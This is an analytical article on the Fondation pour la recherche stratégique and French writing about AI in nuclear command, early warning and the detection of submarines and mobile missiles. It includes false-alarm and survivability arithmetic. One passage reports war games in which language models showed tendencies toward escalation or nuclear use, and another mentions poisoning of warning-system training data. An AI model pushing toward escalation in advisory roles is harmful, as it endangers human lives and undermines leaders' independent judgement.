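# The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on artificial intelligence and nuclear deterrence

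## The foundation, its work on deterrence and the French nuclear posture

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) is a French think tank on defence and international security. Its researchers write on armed forces, arms control and nuclear deterrence, and a few have also written or spoken about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect deterrence. Nuclear deterrence means threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. The threat is credible only while an adversary believes that the weapons would survive a first strike and that the order to use them would reach the forces. AI could influence both beliefs. Software that sorts satellite images and sensor data might find hidden forces. Automated analysis of warning data might give a leader more time to decide, or mislead a leader who has learned to trust it.

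### The foundation and its ties to the state

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) probably dates from 1992–93 as a legal foundation and from 1998 as a merged institute with its present name. On Think Tanks' directory entry *Fondation pour la recherche stratégique* dates it to 1992, and a French government decree of 26 February 1993 made it a foundation of public utility. Those dates are hard to reconcile with the usual account that the FRS arose from a merger of two earlier bodies, because one of them, the Fondation pour les études de défense (FED), was still publishing under its own name almost six years after the decree. The defence ministry's library catalogue lists the FED's monthly *Perspectives stratégiques* (1994), with issues up to December 1998. It also lists a 122-page volume published under the FRS name, *F.R.S. 1998* (1998).

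The foundation is small, with 71 researchers, 26 of them permanent, according to its International Astronautical Federation membership entry.

The French state provides most of the subsidies that the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique receives. The foundation's 2024 accounts list about 1.84 million euros in subsidies, of which the Ministry of the Armed Forces paid 1,225,000, or two thirds. The prime minister's services paid 233,100 euros, the foreign ministry 70,000 and the interior ministry 60,000, bringing the state's share to 86 per cent. The rest came from Taiwan's representative office (150,000 euros), the Korea Foundation (63,520) and Japan's foreign ministry (35,556). These are shares of the subsidies, not of the foundation's total income.

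Readers should know about this funding when an FRS author comments on official doctrine, though it does not prove that a ministry steers the research. At a parliamentary committee hearing in April 2026, where an FRS researcher also testified, Olivier Zajec, who directs a strategy institute at the university Lyon 3, described part of the French expert community, including research centres, as prudently reverential towards official nuclear decisions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026).

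### The Observatoire de la dissuasion and its authors

The foundation publishes much of its work on nuclear weapons in the bulletin of its Observatoire de la dissuasion, a programme on nuclear deterrence. Issue 63 came out in March 2019 and issue 68 in September, so the bulletin was nearly monthly at the time.

Benjamin Hautecouverture, a senior research fellow at the foundation, works on arms control and non-proliferation. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's member-institute page, *Foundation for Strategic Research*, lists him as the foundation's contact person. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of a round table in the 2025–26 session lists him among the speakers on great-power rearmament and arms control law. Héloïse Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, calls him one of the most prolific writers in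 French on AI and nuclear deterrence. Fayet coordinates research on deterrence and proliferation at the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), a separate French think tank.

Emmanuelle Maitre, a research fellow, studies deterrence policy. She testified behind closed doors at the Assemblée nationale in 2023 on the ethics of nuclear deterrence, together with a bishop and a spokesman for the disarmament campaign ICAN France. She was also the FRS witness in April 2026. Stéphane Delory has written about American missile defence in the bulletin.

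The career of Bruno Tertrais, the deputy director, is the foundation's most visible tie to the state. According to the World Economic Forum's biographical page *Bruno Tertrais*, he was special assistant to the defence ministry's director of strategic affairs from 1993 to 2001 and sat on the presidential commission for the defence White Paper in 2007–08. He too has appeared before parliament, at a round table on strategic imbalances and the place of nuclear weapons on 25 February 2020, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2020).

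### Terms

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions on nuclear use and transmit orders. NC3 includes both the transmitter that would send a French president's order to a submarine and the crew that would receive it. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects a missile attack under way, using satellites, radars and analysis.

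A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. For instance, a submarine at sea could still fire after missiles destroyed its home port.

Strategic stability, in the narrower sense that Fayet quotes from Hautecouverture, is a situation in which each nuclear state believes its rivals cannot defeat its deterrent, so none gains by striking first. For example, if the United States and Russia both trust their submarines to survive, neither can hope to win by striking first. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to use nuclear weapons first during a confrontation. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war feels this pressure even if it never wanted the war.

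Under launch on warning, a state may fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. A president might have to launch land-based missiles within minutes, based only on sensor readings. Fayet reasons that a state that doubts its ability to retaliate with a second strike may invest heavily in AI to improve detection and stand ready to launch on warning, and that its safety would then depend on the AI's reliability.

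### The French posture

France has arranged its nuclear forces so that it does not have to act quickly. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, an information brochure the Ministère des Armées published after a presidential speech in March 2026, gives the fullest recent official description of this posture. The ministry says that only the speech counts as doctrine.

France keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft. Four nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) operate from Île Longue, in Brittany. Their M51 missile has a range of about 10,000 kilometres, and a new version, the M51.3, entered service in autumn 2025. At least one armed SSBN is at sea at all times, and others can sail at short notice. The ministry bases its confidence in a second strike on the submarines' mobility, endurance and quietness, and on the size of the ocean.

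Two squadrons of two-seat Rafale fighters can carry the ASMPA-R, a supersonic nuclear missile, and tanker aircraft extend their range. The navy can form a further nuclear force when circumstances require it. An adversary can see aircraft being readied, and the president can call them back, so they are more useful for signalling than a hidden submarine.

Both forces depend on communications. The Ministère des Armées describes hardened operations centres and secure, redundant national transmission networks through which the president can send orders directly to the forces. Fayet notes that the deterrent could not function without these networks, though they are not strictly a third component of it.

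Only the president can order the use of French nuclear weapons. The president also sets the doctrine, fixes the size of the forces, and can raise or lower their alert level openly or discreetly. According to the ministry, this authority comes from the president's direct election by universal suffrage. The prime minister is responsible for a system of checks called *contrôle gouvernemental*, which is meant to guarantee that the weapons are intact and protected, that nobody can use them against the president's directives, and that the president's order, and only that order, will take effect.

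The ministry also rejects any idea of nuclear weapons as battlefield weapons, and President Emmanuel Macron said in 2020 that France "will never take part in a nuclear battle". Fayet describes one option short of full retaliation, a single nuclear warning that France could deliver to an aggressor to restore deterrence and would not repeat. The 2026 brochure keeps this option. France has not ruled out first use, so it could deliver the warning before the other side had fired any nuclear weapon. Its "second strike" capability does not commit it to waiting for a nuclear attack.

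France has had no early-warning system of its own, and Fayet points out that its forces do not rely on a wide missile shield or an advanced detection network. Launch on warning therefore has little place in the French posture. She reports that this defensive design underlies the official view that AI is no concern for the credibility of the French deterrent. The reasoning is sound as long as its premises hold, mainly that nobody can find the submarine on patrol.

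### The speech of 2 March 2026

French presidents customarily give a speech on nuclear deterrence in each term. Macron gave his second at Île Longue on 2 March 2026. The Ministère des Armées counts three changes: a larger arsenal, a policy called *dissuasion avancée*, which Ifri translates as "forward deterrence", and conventional support for the nuclear forces on a European scale.

The increase reverses a long trend. France had cut its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads in 2008, half its Cold War maximum. The government has not said how many warheads it will add, and it will no longer publish the total. Fayet (2026) reports in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* that the armed forces minister spoke of producing the new warheads by about 2030. Maitre offered the deputies three possible motives: the need to deter two or more adversaries acting together,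 improvements in missile defence, and a wish to send a political signal to adversaries and partners. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she also doubted that more warheads alone bring a major strategic gain.

Forward deterrence involves eight partners: Germany, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They may take part in French nuclear exercises, and France may temporarily send parts of its strategic forces to their territory. Fayet stresses that this is not a "nuclear umbrella", meaning a standing guarantee for named countries. France does not share the final decision or the planning, and it alone judges when its vital interests are at stake.

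Macron's speech also dropped the familiar references to "unacceptable damage", to an adversary's "centres of power" as targets, and to "strict sufficiency" as the measure of the arsenal. Fayet thinks the omission of "centres of power" may point to a wider range of targets. Maitre told the committee that the new language on damage does not change the substance of the doctrine, and that the principle behind strict sufficiency remains in different words. The ministry's brochure gives her some support, since it still uses "unacceptable damage" and describes the arsenal as sufficient.

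The conventional support is the part most relevant to AI because it includes early warning. France and Germany have a joint project, JEWEL, to build an early-warning capability, alongside European work on long-range conventional strike and air defence. Fayet judges that JEWEL is in its infancy and that a sovereign French capability is unlikely in the short term. If JEWEL succeeds, France will acquire the kind of warning data that other nuclear states already want AI to analyse, which will weaken one reason for treating AI as other countries' problem.

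### A thin literature

In November 2023 Fayet reviewed French writing on AI and nuclear weapons and found very little. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, had commissioned her survey along with three others on Chinese, Russian and British thinking. She looked at official strategies and speeches, think-tank studies, chiefly from the FRS and Ifri, and articles by military officers. None of the official documents dealt directly with AI in NC3, and only a few of the think-tank and academic papers did. She found no French counterpart to English-language books such as James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb*.

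Her notes support this, since eight of the seventy refer to one FRS article by Hautecouverture and twelve to one article by Pierre Réal, a French general who wrote on AI during his higher military education. These two texts, both from 2019, account for more than a quarter of the references in her survey of the country's thinking.

Fayet gives several reasons: few people in France work on these questions, and many regard the technology as too immature for serious research or doctrine. The French debate on deterrence is also conservative, and most officials in the field treat AI as a non-subject that would spoil the "purity" of deterrence. Nuclear strategy is secret and reserved for the president and the president's personal military staff, so the armed forces' published papers on AI leave it out. The resulting attitude, she says, is that there is nothing to discuss, either because AI is too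 dangerous to talk about or because NC3 is so sensitive that AI will never enter it. She proposes more research in French, with scholarships, a university chair and closer contact between nuclear specialists and data scientists.

The FRS contribution to this literature is short enough to list.

| Date | Author | Item | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Stéphane Delory | Bulletin no. 63, on the US Missile Defense Review | Fayet, who cites it on American missile defence and pre-emptive strike |
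| September 2019 | Benjamin Hautecouverture | Bulletin no. 68, on AI and risks to strategic stability | Fayet, who quotes it at length |
| 1 April 2026 | Emmanuelle Maitre | Oral answer to the defence committee on AI in nuclear decisions | Assemblée nationale record |

Only Hautecouverture's article is mainly about AI and deterrence. Hautecouverture examines whether AI would give nuclear states reasons to strike first or to enlarge their arsenals. The bulletin appears often, so the list may miss shorter items from the years between.

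A little work has appeared outside the FRS since the review. Rocha (2024), a policy paper for the institute that Zajec directs, examines the weak points of NC3 and the French posture. It treats emerging technologies as one of several pressures, which also include disinformation and the mixing of conventional and nuclear capabilities. De Neve (2025) directly addresses AI in nuclear command and control and is in French, but it was written for Belgium's defence institute.

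The subject has also come up in Parliament, where the deputy Frank Giletti asked in April 2026 whether AI strengthens deterrence or makes it less stable. Maitre replied that the vast majority of studies concentrate on the decision to use nuclear weapons, although few governments seriously consider giving up human control of it. She expects more immediate effects on how armed forces conduct nuclear operations, where AI already has many technical uses. She did not name any of these uses, and the largest gap in the French literature is in this area.

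## Hautecouverture's 2019 analysis of AI and strategic stability

Readers know the content of Benjamin Hautecouverture's short article in bulletin no. 68 of the Observatoire de la dissuasion through Fayet, who cites pages 9 to 11, quotes five passages and paraphrases several more. She chose them to illustrate French thinking in general, so the original may have a different balance. In places, her summary does not separate Hautecouverture's reasoning from her own.

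### Two questions and a narrow definition

Hautecouverture divides the debate into two questions. The first is whether AI is upsetting the nuclear balance or is about to, and people disagree over whether concern about the risks is premature or they need anticipating now. The second is whether AI is in principle a risk to stability or an opportunity for it. He calls both questions controversial and observes that the literature finds more risks than opportunities. Separating the questions is useful because they need different evidence. For example, someone can believe that AI would be dangerous in a warning system and also that no state will rely on it for decades.

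Broadly, the question is how far AI-based systems, nuclear or conventional, could disturb the balance between nuclear states. Hautecouverture narrows it by defining stability more strictly, based on each state's confidence in its own deterrent. He therefore judges any use of AI by whether it encourages a state to use nuclear weapons first and whether it encourages larger or more varied arsenals.

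Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) apply nearly the same tests in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Hautecouverture's definition gives more weight to what governments believe. Stability in his sense suffers as soon as a government believes, even wrongly, that a rival's software can find its submarines or mobile missiles.

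### From second strike to launch on warning

In Fayet's account of the article, states began automating parts of their nuclear forces because they wanted a credible second strike. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike builds better sensors, and can then plan to launch on warning. This leaves only minutes to decide, so the state prepares its options in advance and automates part of the detection and communication. Larger arsenals, spread across land, sea and air, added to the planning work.

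AI is therefore a late step in a process that began in the Cold War. De Neve also treats it as part of that process in his study for Belgium's defence institute. Each step is an understandable response to fear of a first strike, but together they have led to a posture in which a sensor error could start a nuclear war. Fayet adds that a machine's assessment of a massive conventional attack could also trigger one.

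Su and colleagues find that states seem more committed to launch on warning than before, despite long expert debate about its dangers. The United States keeps the option for its land-based missiles, and outside analysts describe Russia's posture similarly. American officials believe China may be moving toward the same posture, citing its new missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land.

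### What AI would do in early warning

A warning system must determine within minutes whether a source of heat is a missile, how many missiles there are, where they are going, and whether they amount to an attack. Satellites detect the hot exhaust first, and radars detect the missiles later in flight. Analysts then compare both with what they know of the adversary's behaviour. AI could classify the signals, combine the data and flag unusual activity before a launch. It could also draft the summary and the options that reach the leader.

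Hautecouverture allows that faster detection could give the decision-maker more time. Automated systems could also provide a backup, so that a launch order would still get through if part of the network failed. In Fayet's paraphrase, combining operators with machines should make command systems safer and more reliable in many cases, and further progress in AI should reduce the risks in the longer term. She says French researchers do not expect a machine to take over human responsibility.

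Other authors also argued in 2019 that AI could save time. General Pierre Réal, writing outside the FRS, welcomed any help in analysing the situation and thought AI could save time on discussion, analysis and even requests for an explanation from the other side. Vincent Boulanin, a French researcher at SIPRI, told the broadcaster France 24 in May that fast analysis could give political leaders longer to decide.

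Leaders are less certain to keep those minutes. Fayet quotes a French joint concept on military command from July 2022, according to which automation will compress the decision cycle further. The document covers command in general, not nuclear forces specifically, but the same pressure applies to them. If both sides detect and react faster, each loses the time that its own software saved. Fayet concludes that the French literature attributes instability more to the rising speed of operations than to AI itself.

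When adversaries are close together, AI can save little time because missiles arrive so quickly. Su and colleagues recount that during the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The SIPRI researchers think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI. But faster software would not solve the problem that a radar track does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries.

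### Why an accurate system can still give mostly false alarms

Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a very good warning system may be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. About 9 per cent of the alarms (99 of 1,099) would be real.

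| Illustrative case, over a million days | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detection raised to 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False alarms cut tenfold | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent systems must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Crisis: chance of attack 1 in 100 per day | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Perfect detection would barely help, but AI would make the system much safer if it could cut false alarms. Even then, half the alarms would be false, which is far too many for a state that might launch in response to one.

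The largest improvement comes from a second, independent source, such as a radar that confirms a satellite's detection. The American military describes its own option as depending on warning from several independent sensors. An AI model that processed both streams could remove this protection, because one flaw in the model might produce both alarms. A French joint concept of December 2020, also quoted by Fayet, warns that errors are hard to detect when one AI system's output feeds another without a check.

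In a crisis, an alarm from the same machine is much more likely to be real, because an attack is more likely. But the leader has to estimate how likely an attack is, and an adversary's ordinary precautions can look like preparations for war. If the true chance of attack is still 1 in 10,000 but the leader assumes it is 1 in 100, he or she will think an alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real when the actual chance is 9 per cent.

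### Trust, scarce data and deception

Hautecouverture's main worry about people and machines is that people will trust the machines too much. He writes that analysts are often concerned less about a machine pushing humans out of the decision than about people in the chain of command relying too heavily on algorithms that have repeatedly been right. This is automation bias, though the passages Fayet quotes do not use the term.

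If false alarms in the illustration were cut tenfold, the system would be right on 99.99 per cent of days and would give a false alarm about once in 27 years. An officer could serve a whole career without seeing it fail. If it then sounded, the officer would be inclined to believe it, even though the alarm would be as likely to be false as true. The system's record would consist almost entirely of days without an attack, which are little evidence of how it would perform during one.

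Later authors describe how the bias would work under pressure. Su and colleagues fear that operators will gradually come to mistake a machine's suggestion for their own judgement. Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that short deadlines, ambiguity and extreme stress make people trust machines more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* extends the problem to governments, arguing that the risks states will take with AI depend both on how well the technology works and on how well they believe it works.

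In the best-known false alarm, in 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. The SIPRI researchers use the case to show the danger of immature or poorly tested systems. If the system had worked faultlessly for decades, an operator might have found it harder to doubt.

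Better training would not easily remove the problem, because no state has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack on its territory. Su and colleagues note that there have also been only a few nuclear crises from which a model could learn. Developers would have to use data from missile tests, space launches and simulations. Nobody could therefore measure the 99 per cent detection rate in the illustration for a real attack.

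An adversary can also try to deceive the system. A cyber operation could corrupt a model's training data, and because such models are opaque, the damage would be hard to notice. Shanahan adds the risk of faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation meant to distort the indicators that analysts watch. Little can be inferred about such attacks from a peacetime false-alarm rate, since the attacker chooses when they happen. Citing Hautecouverture's article, Fayet also writes that massive cyberattacks would probably degrade strategic forces, however resilient their design.

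States also have the opposite fear, of missing a fast or stealthy strike, which pushes them towards more sensitive systems. With the same technology, a more sensitive system gives more false alarms. Su and colleagues think the fear of missing a strike could itself speed up the adoption of AI.

### No first use as a remedy

Hautecouverture notes that people who fear AI in these roles now argue for a worldwide policy of no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an adversary uses them first. They present it as a driving force for reducing the strategic risks of AI. Fayet writes in her summary that the policy's benefits for stability are debatable, but it is unclear whether this reservation is hers or Hautecouverture's.

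If software mistakenly reported a massive conventional attack, the promise would limit the harm, because a state that kept its word could not respond with nuclear weapons. The promise would help much less against a false report of nuclear missiles. A government could sincerely believe that the other side had already broken the taboo, and launch in what it thought was retaliation.

India and China show that no-first-use and launch-on-warning policies can coexist. Both have a no-first-use policy, and outside observers suspect both of developing the means to launch on warning. The evidence on India includes missiles stored in sealed canisters, which allow crews to keep the warheads attached. A promise to wait until a nuclear weapon has exploded would address false alarms more directly, but only a state that trusts its forces to survive could risk making it.

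### Newer nuclear states and coordination

Hautecouverture finds some reassurance in history. The established nuclear states have been very conservative about new technology in their forces and prefer robust, proven systems, because their first concern is to avoid new vulnerabilities and keep the weapons reliable. He asks whether India, Pakistan and North Korea, which he counts as having acquired nuclear weapons since the Cold War, have the same safety culture.

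Long experience with nuclear weapons does not guarantee safety, since the Oko failure happened in one of the two oldest arsenals. The three newer nuclear states also differ from one another. India has published an outline of its command structure, in which only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and retired Indian military analysts have called for human oversight and transparency. North Korea's 2022 law provides for pre-emptive nuclear use. Su and colleagues report that neither India nor North Korea has yet stated a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. The Rawalpindi strike suggests that warning time may matter as much as culture, because even a careful state is in danger if it has 45 seconds to decide. Fayet adds that having little territory or smaller forces could also make AI appealing to states such as Israel and North Korea.

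In the last passage Fayet quotes, Hautecouverture argues that if AI is to improve stability, states will have to coordinate to limit new asymmetries and the cycle in which each reacts to the other's advances. He regards nuclear states' ignorance of each other's technology as a risk in its own right. In Réal's French example, an adversary might boast about the role of AI in its deterrent, and France, unsure how much the AI could really decide, might hold back for fear of setting off an unstable system. Shanahan likewise thinks that the mere perception of AI in a rival's nuclear command could be destabilising.

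The quoted passages do not say what states should coordinate. Su and colleagues are more specific, suggesting that nuclear states could tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising and agree on principles for safety and reliability testing. Secrecy is an obstacle because details that would reassure a rival about a warning system could also help that rival deceive the system. Talks on how to test such systems look more feasible than disclosure of their design.

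### How the article compares with foreign research

Four months before Hautecouverture's article, SIPRI published *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), edited by Boulanin, in which 14 experts from Europe and North America considered why AI might become the focus of an arms race and how it might affect nuclear risk. One chapter, by John Borrie, drew lessons from Cold War automation. Hautecouverture's concerns were thus close to those of foreign specialists, and his article presented them in French to readers who had little else on the subject.

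The 2025 reports share Hautecouverture's concern about excessive trust and mutual suspicion, but they also cover uses of AI that the quoted passages leave out. Shanahan mainly argues that AI can influence a nuclear decision without entering the formal command system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could do so. An error in one of these can pass from system to system until it reaches a leader who does not know that AI was involved.

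Language models make this route more likely. Staff may use one to frame a problem or summarise intelligence for routine work, and the text may later enter nuclear planning without being labelled as AI-generated. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He judged the models of September 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for such work. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens his objection that they are brittle. The case for disclosure is still as strong, because people check a better model less often. He expects AI agents, which can act across networks without step-by-step instructions, to be even harder to predict and constrain.

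Because there are so few nuclear crises to learn from, the SIPRI researchers expect developers to fall back on language models, which are trained on text. They cite several studies and war games in which such models showed potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. Simulated crises are weak evidence of what a government would do, but they are a reason not to use a model's advice as an independent check on a leader's instincts.

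Su and colleagues also consider conventional attacks on the warning system. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and aircraft. A state that loses a radar has fewer independent sources for checking an alarm, and may suspect that something worse will follow.

Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This seems to conflict with what Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the French arms procurement agency, told deputies in January 2023: that France's competitors and adversaries were already using such techniques to make early warning more precise. The two statements may concern different things, since Chiva was answering a question about AI but spoke broadly of better information processing. If he meant AI in the warning chain itself, Shanahan's assurance is too strong. Chiva saw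 no threat to the foundations of French deterrence, though he wanted France to keep watching developments with 2050 or 2060 in mind.

### France's own early warning

Because France had no early-warning system of its own in 2023, these dangers applied mostly to other countries' arsenals. The Franco-German JEWEL project has changed France's plans but has not yet changed its early-warning capability.

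A French warning system would also serve a different purpose from one built for launch on warning. With a submarine always at sea, the president does not have to fire before an attack lands. Warning data could instead help to identify the attacker, alert the population and direct missile defences. A false alarm would do much less harm in these roles, and a system whose alarms were usually false might still be worth having. The danger would come from steps short of launch, such as the president raising the alert level of the nuclear forces after a false alarm. An adversary could then see aircraft being readied and have to judge, perhaps with its own software, what France was about to do.

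## Whether AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles

France can wait before responding to a doubtful warning because it expects the submarine on patrol to survive an attack. China and Russia similarly rely on missiles carried on trucks. These forces survive by hiding and moving, and better software could make them easier to find. The FRS has written little on this danger. Most of the French argument about it comes from General Réal and Corentin Brustlein, who headed Ifri's security studies centre at the time.

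### From a sighting to a disarming strike

To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker must succeed at several steps, and one failure can leave the state able to retaliate. Sensors must first pick up a trace of the target, such as a satellite photograph of a large truck leaving a garrison or a faint hum recorded by a microphone on the seabed. Analysts or software must then work out which traces belong to a launcher or a submarine, and follow the target from one sighting to the next. A weapon must arrive before the target moves away. Missile defence must intercept any missiles fired by the forces that survive the strike.

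AI would help most with sorting the data and following the targets. People cannot study every satellite image, but a model can compare each new one with millions of older ones, identify the roads a missile unit tends to use, and predict where a launcher will be at the next satellite pass. AI can also shorten the time between a sighting and a strike. Akita (2026) reports in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* that AI-driven systems sped up targeting in the US-Israeli attack on Iran, and cites a mission that took just over 10 minutes.

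Non-nuclear weapons can also threaten a nuclear arsenal. SIPRI (2025) warned that autonomy in systems with counterforce potential (the ability to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces) could undermine second-strike capabilities. A state could therefore lose confidence in its deterrent even if its rival added no warheads.

### Missile defence and the FRS contribution

Stéphane Delory's March 2019 article was about the US Missile Defense Review, which the Trump administration had published that January. The information about the article comes from one note in Fayet's survey. She cites it when writing that American advances in AI could improve the command of missile defences. She adds that the same advances could serve pre-emptive or even preventive strikes under Prompt Global Strike, a US concept for hitting distant targets quickly. The link to AI may be hers rather than Delory's.

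Defence and attack should be considered together because a first strike leaves fewer warheads for interceptors to stop. To take invented numbers, interceptors that can stop 40 warheads would make little difference against 300, but might stop all 30 left after a first strike.

Schu (2019) notes in *Les défenses anti-missiles américaines en question* that Russia and China were already worried about American missile defences. The US Defense Department's 2019 Missile Defense Review looked beyond ballistic missiles to newer weapons, according to Varnier (2019) in *La Missile Defense Review 2019 du Department of Defense*, a note for the French defence ministry's research institute IRSEM. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mixed Messages On Trump’s Missile Defense Review* rejected the review's claim that missile defences are stabilising. Trump went further in January 2025 by announcing the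 "Golden Dome", a large expansion of air and missile defences, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

Bruno Tertrais of the FRS was less alarmed. In a March 2018 lecture in Paris, *Défense antimissile et dissuasion nucléaire*, which was not about AI, he argued that missile defence can coexist perfectly well with deterrence and that people often reason about it too simply. The first claim is easier to accept while the retaliatory force is intact than after a strike has destroyed most of it.

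Fayet's survey cites no FRS text on submarine detection or counterforce strikes, though the bulletin may have carried later items.

### RAND, Brustlein and Réal

In April 2018 RAND, an American research organisation, published the findings of an expert working group on AI and nuclear war. Government Executive reported in *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) that faster intelligence analysis, combined with more sensors and open-source data, could convince countries that their nuclear forces were at risk. The French site Atlantico covered the study under a headline about humanity possibly ending as early as 2040.

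Brustlein told Atlantico that AI-supported intelligence might make armed forces far better at striking mobile missile launchers. It could also expose forces on land and under the sea that had seemed fairly safe, he said, and nuclear powers that feared for their arsenals might then use them sooner. Fayet's English translation omits Brustlein's opening words, "on pense que" ("people think that"), with which he presented the forecast as a general view.

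In 2019 Réal described the same capability as an asset. He expected AI to find and follow enemy launchers, stealth aircraft and submarines far more effectively than existing means, and he raised the point while discussing how to respond to an attack. Knowing where an enemy's launchers are helps a state recognise preparations for a strike, but the enemy cannot tell whether its launchers are being tracked for warning or for a first strike. Neither man offered evidence of how well such tracking works.

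### The arithmetic of a small submarine fleet

Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary has a 20 per cent chance of locating each submarine at sea, and that finding one does not help it find another. Its chance of locating all of them is 20 per cent if there is one boat, 4 per cent if there are two and 0.8 per cent if there are three. A sensor breakthrough that works against every boat removes the protection that extra boats provide.

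| Submarines at sea | Adversary must find each separately | One breakthrough, with a 20% chance, exposes all | 5% chance of such a breakthrough, otherwise separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 20% | 5% |

Even a small chance of a breakthrough soon outweighs the other factors. In the last column, the risk stays at 5 per cent or more no matter how many submarines are added.

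France may have only one of its four ballistic missile submarines at sea on an ordinary day. According to a witness at a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a second can follow at very short notice, a third needs somewhat longer, and the fourth is in an overhaul that lasts two years. The witness said four was the minimum for being certain of having one at sea. Submarines in port add little protection against a surprise attack, because the adversary knows where they are.

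France can send more boats out in a crisis. Ifri notes French media reports that it had three at sea in early March 2022, in response to President Putin's nuclear rhetoric. In the illustration, having three boats at sea instead of one cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent, provided that France has enough warning to send them out and no single sensor exposes all three.

An attack with a 20 per cent chance of destroying the submarine would still be a terrible risk. Four times out of five, the submarine would survive with 16 missiles carrying up to six warheads each, for a maximum of 96. Covert tracking in peacetime may be the more realistic danger. A French president who learned that a rival had followed a submarine for a whole patrol could no longer assume that waiting was safe.

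### Fear without the capability

Governments act on their own estimate of the danger, which a rival cannot easily correct. The rival has no way to prove that it is unable to find submarines, and if it could find them, it would keep quiet to protect its method. In a crisis, both sides can therefore come under growing pressure to disperse missiles, raise alert levels or fire first, even if the tracking software does not exist.

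Su and colleagues find doubts about second-strike forces in several nuclear states, and think that a state with a smaller or less advanced arsenal would be more tempted to strike first. Their evidence is mostly predictions. A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous vehicles threaten US submarines, and recommended missiles on trucks as a remedy. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had written in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried that their own such missiles would be vulnerable once the technology for tracking them matured.

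In November 2026, the New York Times found similar fears in more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing forecast that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the newspaper's investigation does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing.

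A second example shows how much a 90-second decision would help an attacker against a mobile launcher. Suppose the launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, a warhead destroys it if it lands within three kilometres, and the attacker loses track of it when deliberation begins. The attacker then has to cover every place the launcher could have reached.

| Decision time | Missile flight time | Distance the launcher can cover | Warheads needed for one launcher |
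|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 km | about 280 |
| 90 seconds | 30 minutes | 31.5 km | about 110 |
| 90 seconds | 10 minutes | 11.5 km | about 15 |
| Any | Any, if the attacker tracks the launcher throughout and can steer the missile | Does not matter | 1 |

Real launchers mostly stay on roads, so the true numbers would be lower, but the pattern would be similar. Deciding faster greatly reduces the number of warheads needed, but the attack remains hopeless. Firing from closer range helps more, and continuous tracking changes the problem entirely. Chinese planners therefore have more to fear from American sensors than from faster American decisions.

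China is already making its forces harder to destroy. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. It was interested in reacting faster before the current alarm about AI. A 2015 defence white paper prioritised early warning and rapid response to help the arsenal survive, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. AI gives China one more reason to continue. Noude relays the newspaper's judgement that fear of AI may make China less willing to limit its arsenal of about 620 warheads.

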